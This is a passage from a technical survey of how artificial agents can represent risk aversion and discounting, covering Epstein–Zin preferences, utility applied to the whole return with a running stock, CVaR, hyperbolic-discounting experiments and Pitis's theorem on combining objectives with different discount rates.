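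Epstein and colleagues also consider two defences of paying a large premium for early information. The first is that early news might relieve anxiety. But anxiety is worse when the wait is longer, so a person's willingness to bear the same risk would change as the date approached, and recursive preferences rule out this form of time inconsistency. The second, suggested by Kreps and Porteus, is that the information could be useful for decisions the model leaves out. Epstein and colleagues find this plausible in theory but want a more concrete story before they believe it could justify a large premium.

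For an artificial agent, both defences look weaker. A designer has no obvious reason to build in anxiety, and can add any decisions missing from the model. Any expected-utility agent will then pay for information that improves those decisions. The agent may also be spending someone else's money. Armstrong and Buescu (2019), who design objectives for pension funds in *Collectivised Post-Retirement Investment*, similarly find it hard to justify paying to receive, or to avoid, information that one cannot act on. They want preferences that depend only on the probabilities of different incomes and lifespans, and Epstein–Zin preferences have that property only when ρ = 1/ψ.

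The reply is that a small timing premium may be acceptable in exchange for separate parameters. Epstein, who helped invent the model, has always held this view, though he and his coauthors complain that applied researchers accepted the premium without checking its size. The model's two parameters, ρ and ψ, control preferences about risk, smoothing over time and the timing of news. A designer who sets them to fit the first two cannot adjust the third.

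*Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) reports an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer in which roughly 40 percent of subjects were indifferent to whether they got news early or late. Meissner and Pfeiffer also predicted each subject's premium for early news from separate measurements of risk and time preferences, and the predictions correlated negatively with the observed premiums. So copying a person's ρ and ψ into this formula may give the agent a taste for early news that the person doesn't have.

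### Giving up consistency instead

Kubler and colleagues point out that standard models can't combine all three of time consistency, full separation of risk from time, and indifference to the timing of news. Epstein–Zin preferences lack indifference to timing. The alternative they study, which Selden and Stux proposed in 1978, lacks time consistency. Under this alternative, the agent takes a certainty equivalent for each future date separately, as seen from today, then adds up the discounted utilities of those amounts. In the limiting case above, the final period is worth 1.5 however early the coin is tossed, so the total is always 2.5.

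The agent may abandon its plan when it recalculates after news arrives. For example, suppose ρ is still 2, ψ is still infinite, there is still no discounting, and a fair coin is about to be tossed. Tails gives the agent consumption of 1 and then 3. If the coin lands heads, the agent can choose 3 and then 1, or 1 and then 2.9. Before the toss, it plans to choose 1 and then 2.9, because its consumption at each date then hardly depends on the coin. It values this plan at 1 + 2.95 = 3.95 and the alternative at only 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. But once the coin has landed heads, tails no longer matters, and the agent prefers 3 and then 1 because the total is 4 rather than 3.9.

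Kubler and colleagues prove that such reversals disappear in a standard investment problem if the certainty-equivalent return on the agent's portfolio is the same in every state at a given date. The two models then lead to identical choices, even though only the Epstein–Zin agent would give anything up for early news. For returns that break this condition, they estimate that inconsistency lowers welfare by about 1 percent for ψ between 0.5 and 0.75 and about 4 percent for ψ = 1.5, with ρ = 10. They warn against comparing these losses directly with a timing premium of 30 percent because they used a much simpler process for returns.

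### The monotonicity objection

A second objection is that an Epstein–Zin agent may choose a plan that turns out worse than an available alternative whatever happens. The earlier agent, with infinite ψ, ρ = 2 and no discounting, does this when a coin is tossed in the final period. Plan A gives a sure 1 and then 1 or 3, for a total of 2 or 4. Plan B gives nothing at first and then 1.9 or 3.9. The agent doesn't care when it consumes, so once the result is known it would rather have had A, by 0.1, whichever way the coin lands. Yet before the toss it values A at 2.5 and B at 2.56, and it chooses B because moving consumption into the risky period makes the gamble proportionally smaller.

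Preferences that never do this are called monotone. Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, worked out which recursive preferences qualify, and several of the Epstein–Zin models don't. Two families do. In Uzawa–Epstein preferences, the discount factor varies with consumption, much as Pitis's varies with the state and action. In risk-sensitive preferences, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced to economics, the agent applies the CARA certainty equivalent to the next period's value:

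Vₜ = u(cₜ) + γ·(−1/α)·ln Eₜ[exp(−αVₜ₊₁)].

The curvature of u governs smoothing over time, and α adds caution about risk. The formula is monotone because adding a sure amount to every outcome raises a CARA certainty equivalent by exactly that amount, so the agent gains nothing by moving consumption into the gamble. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) shows that monotonicity and the axioms of recursive preferences together require this one-for-one shift for agents that don't know the probabilities.

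Monotonicity also affects how risk aversion changes saving. Bommier and Le Grand (2019) prove in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings* that an agent with monotone recursive preferences and uncertain income always saves more when it is more risk-averse. Under Epstein–Zin preferences, greater risk aversion can increase or decrease saving, so a designer who raises ρ to make an agent build up reserves may make it save less.

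One reply is that the objection doesn't apply to the important case ψ = 1, where the Epstein–Zin formula becomes the risk-sensitive one, with ln V as the value and α = ρ − 1, and is therefore monotone. Another is that α has units in the monotone alternative, so a value of α that suits small stakes may be far too cautious for large ones, whereas Epstein–Zin preferences over gambles don't change if every amount doubles. The risk-sensitive agent also still prefers early news if γ is below 1, and the premiums at ψ = 1 in the table above are for a monotone agent.

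A defender could also argue that the final outcome is not all that counts, since the agent has to live with uncertainty along the way. This may be reasonable for a person, but it is harder to accept for an AI agent whose principal receives less whether the coin lands heads or tails. The date-by-date model of Kubler and colleagues does no better here, since its plan for heads gives up 0.1 without gaining anything under tails.

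The extra parameter lets a designer specify aversion to bad periods that occur together. Bommier (2003), in *Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution and Correlation Aversion*, shows that the gap between ρ and 1/ψ is related to this aversion. Suppose an agent faces two gambles, each settled by a fair coin toss. The first gives either 1 in both of two periods or 3 in both. The second gives 1 in one period and 3 in the other, and the toss determines the order. Discounted expected utility with a discount factor of 1 ranks the gambles equally because the odds in each period are the same. With infinite ψ and ρ = 2, an agent that learns the result at the start values the first gamble at 3 and the second at 4. A designer may well want an agent to treat a long run of failures as worse than the same number of failures scattered among successes.

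### Caution at every step

The risk-sensitive formula belongs to a wider family, in which the agent applies some measure of risk to the value of the next state at every step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ·μ[V(s′)] }.

Here μ can be any one-step certainty equivalent, or a cruder measure such as the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach for Markov decision processes in 2010. Researchers call the result a nested risk measure because each measure is applied inside the one before it. *Stochastic Optimal Growth Model with Risk Sensitive Preferences* (2015) notes that the risk-sensitive version connects control theory with Epstein–Zin preferences.

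Nesting gives time consistency because a better value in any later state can only improve the value today. In Moghimi and colleagues' grid, the agent with γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5 set out for T₃ and later wanted to switch to T₄, because it discounted the payoffs before applying the risk penalty. A nested agent applies the penalty first and then discounts. It values T₃ at 3.73 and T₄ at 4.19 from the start, so it heads for T₄ and never wants to change course.

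But the nested agent is also more cautious, since the other formula valued T₃ at 4.65. Applying an entropic measure t steps ahead works like applying it to the discounted payoff with a larger α of α/γ^t. Five steps ahead, an α of 0.5 works like one of about 1.5.

Other measures compound even without discounting. Suppose an agent tosses 100 coins, earns 1 for each head, and judges a gamble by the average of its worst half. This measure gives about 46 when applied once to the total, slightly below the mean of 50, but zero when applied at every toss. The worst half of a single toss is a tail, so the agent values the last toss at nothing, then the one before it, and so on back to the first, as if every toss would land tails. The agent's caution therefore depends on how the designer divides time, such as whether all the tosses count as one step or each counts separately.

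The undiscounted entropic measure does not have this problem. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so applying the measure step by step gives the same answer as applying it once to the whole return. With most other measures, a designer who wants moderate caution over a long run has to choose very mild caution at each step, and recalibrate if the number of steps changes.

### Recursive preferences in planning and learning

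Economists have solved large planning problems with separate parameters. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, put Epstein–Zin preferences into a model of the economy and climate with nine state variables, and used a few million core hours on a supercomputer. In their benchmark case with uncertain economic growth, an extra ton of carbon emitted in 2005 does $61 of damage, 65 percent more than without the uncertainty. The figure ranges from $35 to $115 as they vary key parameters, including ρ and ψ, so the policy advice depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows precisely.

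Neural networks are beginning to do some of this work. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* (2026) sets up a household saving problem with Epstein–Zin preferences, four sources of randomness and a borrowing limit. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (2026) cites a reinforcement learning paper on time-consistent learning of optimal consumption under the same preferences.

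Learning from experience adds a difficulty that planning with known probabilities avoids. An ordinary algorithm can update its estimate from one observed next state at a time because the errors average out. Here they don't, because the expectation is raised to a power. If the next value is 2 or 4 with equal probability and ρ = 2, the certainty equivalent is 2.67. An algorithm that computes a certainty equivalent from each single observation gets 2 half the time and 4 the other half, so its estimate averages 3, the same as with no risk aversion. One remedy is to learn E[V(s′)^(1−ρ)] for each state and action, which single observations estimate without bias, and to apply the outer powers only when computing V.

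## The view that utility should apply to the whole return

Suppose an agent earns 1 or 0 in each of two periods. In one plan, a single fair coin flip determines the earnings in both periods. In the other, each period has its own fair coin flip. An agent that adds up a utility for each period is indifferent between the plans because the odds in each period are the same, regardless of how sharply its utility curves or how it discounts. But the agent earns nothing in total half the time under the first plan and a quarter of the time under the second.

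An agent can tell the plans apart if it applies utility once, to the whole return. Both plans have an expected return of 1. Under CARA utility with α = 1 and no discounting, the single coin has a certainty equivalent of −ln[(1 + e⁻²)/2], or about 0.57. The two separate coins have a certainty equivalent of about 0.38 each, or 0.76 together.

An agent with Epstein–Zin preferences can also favour the two coins, but it will prefer to learn the outcome either early or late. An agent that maximises the utility of the whole return has no such preference, because it cares only how likely each stream of rewards is.

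### A second curve around the sum

Economists name this form after Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman, who studied risk aversion over several commodities in 1974. If consumption at each date counts as a separate commodity, the objective is

E[f(D(0)u(c₀) + D(1)u(c₁) + D(2)u(c₂) + …)].

The outer function f is increasing, so it doesn't change the ranking of streams that are certain. As *Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom-Mirman preferences in continuous time* (2024) explains, the inner function u determines trade-offs over time when there is no risk, and the designer can then adjust caution through f. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to discounted expected utility.

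The outer function also controls the agent's aversion to bad periods that occur together. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) shows that an agent with this kind of objective has that aversion if and only if f is concave. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) lists related work as far back as Bruno de Finetti's in 1952.

Armstrong and Buescu, who use this form for pensions, go further and argue that discounted expected utility doesn't model risk aversion at all. They call the inner sum the person's satisfaction. Someone who maximises discounted expected utility is maximising expected satisfaction, and so is neutral towards risk in satisfaction. The curvature of u makes such a person turn down gambles over money, but it reflects only that each extra pound brings less satisfaction than the last.

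A critic could reply that if the rewards already measure how good each outcome is, a second curve counts caution twice. This is right if the designer worked out the rewards by asking which gambles people would accept in a single period, but not if the designer used choices about timing, which contain no information about risk. So a designer needs to know where the rewards came from before adding f.

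Caution about the total can also look like impatience. Suppose an agent has 2 units to consume over two periods, but its run has an even chance of ending after the first. With square-root utility in each period and no discounting, an agent that maximises the expected sum consumes 1.6 units in the first period. An agent that applies CARA utility with α = 1 to the sum consumes about 1.75, because consuming more early raises its total in the case where the run ends early and the total is lowest. Armstrong and Buescu make a similar point about retirement: choosing a constant income means ignoring the risk of dying young and enjoying little of it.

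### Why the agent needs a memory

A drawback of applying utility to the total return is that the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the expected square root of its total. A coin flip first gives it 10 or nothing, and it then chooses between a certain 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing. It should take the certain 2 if the flip gave it nothing, but the gamble if the flip gave it 10.

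If the agent has 10, taking the certain 2 gives it a utility of √12, or 3.46, while the gamble gives it an average utility of 3.52, so it gambles. If it has nothing, the certain 2 gives it 1.41 and the gamble averages only 1.12, so it takes the 2. This plan has a certainty equivalent of 6.08. An agent that has forgotten the first result does best by always taking the 2, which has a certainty equivalent of 5.95.

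Armstrong and Buescu prove that the agent can ignore its past only if f is linear or exponential. An exponential f works because past rewards cancel when the agent compares options, just as existing wealth does under CARA utility. If rewards are discounted, an agent with exponential utility still needs to know the date, because the date determines how much the remaining rewards count.

The risk measures that researchers apply to discounted returns differ in a similar way. One common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction τ of outcomes. According to *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024), an agent has to take its history into account to maximise CVaR, but not to maximise the entropic risk measure or its close relative, entropic value at risk.

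### Keeping a running total

Fortunately, the agent doesn't have to remember everything. In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed that an agent can maximise CVaR if it adds one running total of past rewards to the state. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extended this form of state augmentation to many other objectives. They call the running total the agent's stock, and update it after each reward:

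cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ)/γ.

Dividing by γ converts past rewards into the units of the next step. If γ = 0.8 and the agent starts with no stock, an immediate reward of 4 becomes a stock of 5, because 4 now counts as much as 5 one step later. A reward of 3 at the next step then brings the stock to (5 + 3)/0.8 = 10. From the start, the two rewards are worth 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4, which is also 0.8² × 10. In general,

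c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ),

where Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, measured in the units of step t. An agent that makes cₜ + Gₜ as good as possible therefore does the same for the whole return, provided that multiplying by γᵗ doesn't change its preferences.

An ordinary algorithm stores the average future return for each state and action, but an average is not enough when f is curved. Pires and colleagues have the agent estimate the probability distribution of future returns for each combination of state, stock and action. To choose an action, the agent adds its stock to every possible return, applies f to each result, and picks the action with the highest average.

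The agent's stock need not start at zero, and a negative starting stock sets a target for how much the agent collects. Pires and colleagues describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each apple, doesn't discount, and tries to finish with its stock as close to zero as possible. It collects three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. They also trained a single agent to reach different chosen scores in the Atari game Pong by changing the starting stock.

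### What the objective must satisfy

This method finds the best policy over a finite horizon if the objective has two properties, and Pires and colleagues prove that it can fail if either is missing.

One property is indifference to mixtures. If plan A is at least as good as plan B whatever the outcome of a random event, A must also be at least as good before the event. Every expected utility has this property, but a variance penalty doesn't, which is why a penalty of 3 gave an even chance of 1 or 0 a score of −0.25, lower than the score of a guaranteed 0.

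The other property is indifference to γ, which means that multiplying every return by γ never reverses a preference. Square-root utility has this property because the multiplication scales every utility by the same factor. CARA utility lacks it when γ is below 1, because an agent with fixed α accepts more proportional risk when the amounts are smaller.

For endless runs with discounting, Pires and colleagues also assume a limit on how steep f can be. Suppose an agent only wants a return above zero, and at each step it can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Stopping now is never strictly better than planning to stop at the next step, because the return ends above zero either way. An agent that breaks these ties in favour of waiting never collects the reward. Pires and colleagues show that their algorithm can produce this behaviour, because the agent's utility jumps at zero. They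 don't know whether the limit is strictly necessary or whether a weaker condition would be enough.

### Any discount function

Moghimi and colleagues removed the requirement of indifference to γ by adding the date to the state. Their method allows any discount function that never increases, and the update becomes

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ) × D(t)/D(t+1).

Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the conversion from one step to the next doubles the stock at first but adds only a tenth by the tenth step. When the agent compares actions at step t, it multiplies its stock and future return by D(t) to get the return as judged from the start. The designer can therefore use CARA utility even with discounting.

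The agent plans backwards from a known last step T, where no future return remains. At T − 1, for every state and every possible stock, it works out the distribution of rewards from each action and chooses the one with the highest expected utility of the total. At T − 2, it combines the rewards available there with the distributions that its later choices will produce, and chooses again, continuing in this way back to the start. In the square-root example, planning backwards gives an expected utility of 3.52 if the agent has 10 and 1.41 if it has nothing. The average is 2.47, which corresponds to the certainty equivalent of 6.08.

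Moghimi and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best policy for any objective that is indifferent to mixtures. The policy depends on the date, the state and the stock. The agent never wants to abandon this policy as long as it keeps judging outcomes by the preferences it held at the start, but that assumption is disputed.

### Choosing the starting stock

CVaR is not an expected utility of the return, because the outcomes that count as the worst depend on the policy. An agent can still maximise it because CVaR belongs to a family called optimised certainty equivalents:

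OCE(G) = max over c₀ of { −c₀ + E[f(c₀ + G)] }.

For any fixed starting stock c₀, the expectation is an ordinary expected utility, so the agent can plan for it. The designer then searches for the starting stock that maximizes the whole expression. The choice of f determines the risk measure.

| Risk measure | f(x) |
|---|---|
| Mean | x |
| CVaR of the worst fraction τ | 0 above zero, x/τ below |
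| Mean-CVaR, with weight λ on the mean | λx above zero, [λ + (1 − λ)/τ]x below |
| Entropic risk measure | [1 − exp(−αx)]/α |
| Mean minus κ times the variance | x − κx² up to x = 1/(2κ), then constant |

Suppose that policy A returns 100 with 90 percent probability and 20 with 10 percent, that policy B always returns 70, and that the designer cares about the worst fifth of outcomes. Half of A's worst fifth is 20 and half is 100, so its CVaR is 60, while B's is 70. An agent that starts with a stock of −100 minimises its expected shortfall below 100, so it chooses A. A falls short by 8 on average, and the formula gives 100 − 8/0.2 = 60. An agent that starts at −70 chooses B, which never falls short of 70, and the formula gives 70. No other starting stock gives more, so the designer picks −70 and the agent follows B.

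Mean-CVaR is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. With equal weights, A is worth half of 92 plus half of 60, or 76, so the agent would choose A instead.

The table uses a modified variance penalty whose f stays flat after its peak. The resulting score equals the usual penalised score if no return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2κ). With κ = 3, an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth about 0.08 instead of −0.25, so the agent no longer refuses a chance of gain that carries no risk of loss.

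In practice, the agent learns approximate distributions and the designer tries starting stocks on a grid. If L is the steepest slope of f, εₜ is the error in the learned distribution at step t and δ is the grid spacing, Moghimi and colleagues show that the loss is at most

2L·[D(0)ε₀ + D(1)ε₁ + … + D(T−1)ε_T₋₁] + (1 + L)δ/2.

A designer who focuses on a smaller tail gets a looser guarantee. For CVaR of the worst tenth, L is 10, so a grid spacing of 20 alone could cause a loss of up to 110.

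### How discounting erodes caution

When CARA utility applies to the discounted return, the agent becomes less cautious as the run goes on. Discounting shrinks a gamble at step t by γᵗ before the utility function is applied, so in the units of step t the agent behaves as if its risk aversion were αγᵗ. With α = 1.5 and γ = 0.8, the effect on an even gamble between 10 and nothing is as follows.

| Step | Effective risk aversion | Certainty equivalent at that step |
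|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 3.17 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 4.78 |

By step 20, the agent values the gamble at almost its expected amount of 5. Nested risk measures avoid this because they apply the same α at every step.

Moghimi and colleagues prove that choices approach risk neutrality under CARA utility and, more generally, under any smooth, strictly increasing f with bounded curvature, as long as rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. Choices under mean-CVaR also become risk-neutral, but for a different reason. If rewards are positive, the agent's stock grows until no future loss could bring it below zero, and f is linear above zero.

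Under pure CVaR, f is flat above zero, so an agent with enough stock is indifferent among all actions that keep it safe. Ties can also occur before the agent receives any reward. In the grid of six targets, an agent that cares only about the worst tenth of outcomes and discounts hyperbolically values T₄ and T₆ equally, at 2.5, although T₆ has an even chance of yielding more. Moghimi and colleagues recommend keeping a small weight on the mean.

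Whether the loss of caution is a defect depends on why the designer discounts. If later outcomes matter less, taking more risk with them is reasonable. But if γ is there to keep learning stable, the agent's effective risk aversion falls for a reason unrelated to anyone's preferences. Even with γ = 0.99, it halves every 69 steps. Armstrong and Buescu avoid the problem by not discounting, arguing that income in old age deserves the same weight as income at retirement. With exponential f, removing discounting also keeps the agent's preferences about the future constant over time.

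The fading does make endless runs easier to plan. Moghimi and colleagues analyse a scheme in which the agent follows its risk-averse policy up to a planning horizon and then switches to a stationary, risk-neutral policy with exponential discounting. For the entropic risk measure, they show that the switch lowers the certainty equivalent by at most

αΔ²S²/8,

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards and S is the sum of the discount weights from the switch onwards. With α = 1.5, γ = 0.8 and rewards between 0 and 1, switching after ten steps costs at most 0.054. With γ = 0.99, the agent would have to wait about 520 steps for the same guarantee.

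Plain hyperbolic weights don't have a finite sum, so Moghimi and colleagues cap the step-by-step discount factor after the planning horizon, which makes the tail exponential. They present the scheme as a tool for analysis, not a practical algorithm. Their proof relies on the entropic measure's one-for-one response to sure gains, so it doesn't cover mean-CVaR.

### Saving for two goals

Moghimi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated investor who starts with 100. The investor can buy an early goal for 100 halfway through the run and a late goal for 150 at the end. Each period, it also chooses one of 15 portfolios, with expected returns from 5.3 to 8.9 percent and volatility from 3.7 to 19.5 percent. The reward for buying a goal is the utility the experimenters assign to it.

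When both goals had a utility of 1,000, the investor bought the early one whenever it could afford to. The table shows how often it reached each goal when the late one had a utility of 2,000. The figures are averages over three training runs, each tested on 10,000 episodes. For the 30-period version, Moghimi and colleagues scaled down the returns in each period to keep the two horizons comparable.

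| Objective and discounting | Early goal, 10 periods | Late goal, 10 periods | Early goal, 30 periods | Late goal, 30 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, γ = 1 | 23.7% | 77.2% | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Mean, γ = 0.99 | 25.7% | 73.5% | 27.5% | 69.8% |
| Mean, hyperbolic (k = 0.05) | 28.3% | 73.7% | 43.8% | 58.7% |
| CVaR of worst tenth, γ = 1 | 98.6% | 1.0% | 88.9% | 6.2% |
| CVaR of worst tenth, hyperbolic (k = 0.05) | 97.7% | 2.2% | 84.2% | 8.7% |

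Over 30 periods, hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral investor much more likely to buy the early goal. It had little effect on the risk-averse investor, which chose safer portfolios and nearly always bought the early goal when it could. This caution lowered its average total utility, which was 1,007 with γ = 1 and 10 periods, compared with 1,782 for the risk-neutral investor.

Moghimi and colleagues interpret the shift towards the early goal as a preference reversal that exponential discounting can't capture, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. When rewards can arrive on only two dates, the discount function affects a risk-neutral investor's best policy only through the ratio of the weights at those dates. Over 30 periods, this ratio is 0.70 for the hyperbolic investor and 0.86 for the exponential investor with γ = 0.99, but it would also be 0.70 for an exponential investor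 with γ = 0.9765. The result may therefore show only that the hyperbolic investor was more impatient over that time.

The risk-averse results also suggest that the algorithm learned less well over the longer horizon. When both goals were worth 1,000 and γ was 1, the investor reached the early goal in 99.8 percent of the 10-period episodes. In the 30-period version, it reached the early goal in 84.8 percent of episodes and the late one in 7.3 percent, so at least 7.9 percent ended with neither. Those failures make up most of the worst tenth of outcomes, which the investor was supposed to protect. By holding each portfolio for three periods at a time, it should have been able to do about as well as in the 10-period version, so the difference is probably a learning error rather than a result of its preferences.

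### Fifty Atari games

The larger experiment, on 50 Atari games, tested hyperbolic discounting with risk-neutral agents. Backward planning is impractical in such games, so Moghimi and colleagues approximated the hyperbolic discount function with a weighted sum of ten exponential functions. The agent learns a separate distribution of returns for each discount factor, then combines these distributions to choose an action.

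A 2019 method by William Fedus and colleagues combines such estimates using fixed weights, so the agent in effect restarts its hyperbolic discounting at every step. Moghimi and colleagues instead multiply each weight by γᵢᵗ, where γᵢ is that estimate's discount factor, and rescale the weights. Higher discount factors therefore gain influence as the game proceeds, and the agent keeps discounting rewards from the start of the game. The approximation needs enough discount factors to work. In the grid example, it found the correct plan in one of the three hyperbolic cases with three factors, in two with six factors, and in all three with ten.

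They trained each agent three times per game, for 40 million frames, and compared their agent's average return with that of four others.

| Comparison agent | Games in which the new agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Fixed weights, with the date as an input | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Ten discount factors, acting on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

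Giving the fixed-weight agent the date cuts the median improvement by more than half, so much of the advantage over the original method seems to come from knowing the date. The remaining 8 percent improvement is better evidence for keeping a consistent objective. Neither exponential agent received the date, which makes those comparisons harder to interpret.

The training runs were also shorter than the usual 200 million frames, and Moghimi and colleagues left out several especially difficult games. They don't claim state-of-the-art scores. Their methods currently work only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, so a robot that sets a continuous force or speed would need a different algorithm. Because every Atari agent was risk-neutral, the investor with two goals was the only test case that combined caution with hyperbolic discounting.

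## The view that objectives with different discount rates need history-dependent weights

An agent with one reward can follow any discount function if it tracks the date and what it has already earned, but an agent with several objectives may need several discount functions at once. If it does, a designer who uses the same γ for every objective misrepresents at least one. Pitis proves that no Markovian reward can combine such objectives without violating a condition that most designers would want to keep. He proposes making the weight of each objective depend on the history so far.

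### What procrastination costs

In Pitis's example, play gives a reward of 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns. Pitis compares four plans.

| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
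| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But an agent that replans each day with the same weights always finds the same four values, so it keeps putting off work and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

A designer could avoid this with a rule that doesn't depend on history, such as always working, which loses only 0.20 of the possible 3.20. In this example, most of the loss comes from re-planning, and the gain from using history is fairly small.

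### Why the objectives have to be added

The agent in the example adds its objectives, and John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem rules out most other ways of combining them to avoid the problem. In *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, Zuber (2015) states that if all individuals and a social observer maximise expected utility, and the observer prefers one gamble to another whenever every individual does, then the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

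Pitis needs only Pareto indifference, which means that if two options are equally good under every objective, they are equally good under the combined preference. This condition also forces a weighted sum, but by itself it allows zero or negative weights.

To see why, suppose that one outcome gives Alice a utility of 4 and Bob nothing, and another gives Bob 4 and Alice nothing. An even gamble between them has an expected utility of 2 for each person, so each is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 2 for both. By Pareto indifference, the combined preference must rank the two options equally. It also follows expected utility, so it must value the gamble at the average of its values for the two outcomes. A rule that scores each outcome by the worse-off person's utility values the sure option at 2 and the gamble at 0, so it violates Pareto indifference. The same test applies to every gamble,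 and only weighted sums of the two people's utilities (plus a constant) always pass it.

Skalse and Abate also arrived at a weighted sum, using a different argument, but they assumed that all rewards share one discount factor γ. Even a weighted sum causes problems when the discount factors differ.

### The impossibility theorem

Pitis requires the combined preference to satisfy the same axioms as each objective: the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, indifference between plans that produce identical behaviour, time consistency, and independence from the past. He proved in 2019 that the value of a preference satisfying these axioms is the current reward plus γ times the value of what comes next, where γ may vary by state and action. The combined preference must also satisfy Pareto indifference.

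Take two objectives and fix the agent's first action. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards it brings, and let V₁ and V₂ be the expected values, for each objective, of the plan that the agent follows afterwards. Harsanyi's theorem says that the combined value is a weighted sum both before and after the action. The value of the whole plan can therefore be written in two ways:

w₁(r₁ + γ₁V₁) + w₂(r₂ + γ₂V₂) = r + γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂),

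where r and γ are the combined reward and discount factor for that action. (Harsanyi's constant can be absorbed into r.) Rearranging gives

r − w₁r₁ − w₂r₂ = w₁(γ₁ − γ)V₁ + w₂(γ₂ − γ)V₂.

The left side depends only on the first action, so the right side must stay the same whatever the agent does next. V₁ and V₂ do change with what it does next. If there are three continuation plans whose pairs of values don't lie on a straight line, the equation can hold for all of them only if both terms on the right vanish. With non-zero weights, that means

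γ₁ = γ = γ₂.

Letting the combined discount factor vary by state and action is no escape, because the argument applies to each state and action separately.

The procrastination example has three such plans. Always playing has the values (1, 0), always working has (0, 3), and playing for a day before working has (0.5, 2.7). With equal weights, the right side is 0.5 − γ for the first plan, 2.7 − 3γ for the second and 2.68 − 3.2γ for the third. The first two are equal only if γ = 1.1, which makes both −0.6 but the third −0.84.

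The agent's preference between the two plans reverses when both are postponed by a day. If the agent starts today, playing for a day and then working is worth 3.20, while always working is worth 3.00. If both plans start a day later, always working is worth 2.70 and playing first is worth 2.68. With a single discount factor, the delay could change the size of the gap between the plans but couldn't reverse it.

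### Letting the weights change

Pitis gives up the requirement that the combined preference ignore the past. The agent still maximises a weighted sum, but after each step it multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's own discount factor:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × γᵢ/γ.

The common γ rescales all the weights equally, so it doesn't change which plan is best. If the combined reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, the two expressions for the value of a plan are now equal whatever the agent does next.

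Starting with equal weights and leaving out the common γ, the agent in the example does the following.

| Day | Weight of play | Weight of work | Weighted reward from play | Weighted reward from work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Play |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.270 | Work |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 | Work |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.219 | Work |

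The agent plays for one day and then works, for a total of 3.20. Because its weights are updated, it arrives at the same plan when it re-plans each morning.

The combined reward is no longer Markovian, since play brings 0.5 on the first day and 0.25 on the second. But the agent only has to track one extra number for each objective. If every discount factor is constant, the date is enough, because each objective's weight is its starting weight times γᵢᵗ. If discount factors vary by state or action, the agent has to keep a running product. Adding these numbers to the state makes the reward Markovian again, so a defender of the single reward can treat this as another case where the original state was too small. Moghimi and colleagues use the same update in their Atari agent to combine ten exponential estimates of one reward.

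Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, derive the same rule for groups of people and show that it can be described more simply. An agent with changing weights behaves exactly like one that keeps its weights fixed and measures every return from the original starting date. The weights seem to change only because the agent measures returns from the current date each time it re-plans.

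### What the axioms leave open

The theorem specifies how the weights must change but not their starting values. If play begins with twice the weight of work, the weighted rewards on the first four days are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for play, and 0.3, 0.27, 0.243 and 0.219 for work. The agent then plays for three days instead of one and is just as consistent.

Doubling the weight on play has the same effect as doubling the utilities assigned to it. Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer either set of numbers, since multiplying a utility function by 2 leaves its ranking of gambles unchanged. So a weight has no meaning until someone decides how to compare units of the two objectives. If the objectives belong to two principals, this is the old problem of comparing utilities between people.

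The combined discount factor, γ, is also undetermined. With γ = 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play falls to 0.56, 0.31 and 0.17. With γ = 1, both weights fall as in the table. The agent makes the same choices either way, but the value of γ matters if the designer later adds another objective. On day 4, a new objective with a weight of 1 counts as much as work if γ = 0.9 and 1.37 times as much if γ = 1.

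Pitis calls this a normative question. The axioms only require the agent's judgements to be consistent over time, and many incompatible sets of judgements meet that requirement. Somebody still has to decide how much weight each objective should get and when it began to count.

### Groups that discount at different rates

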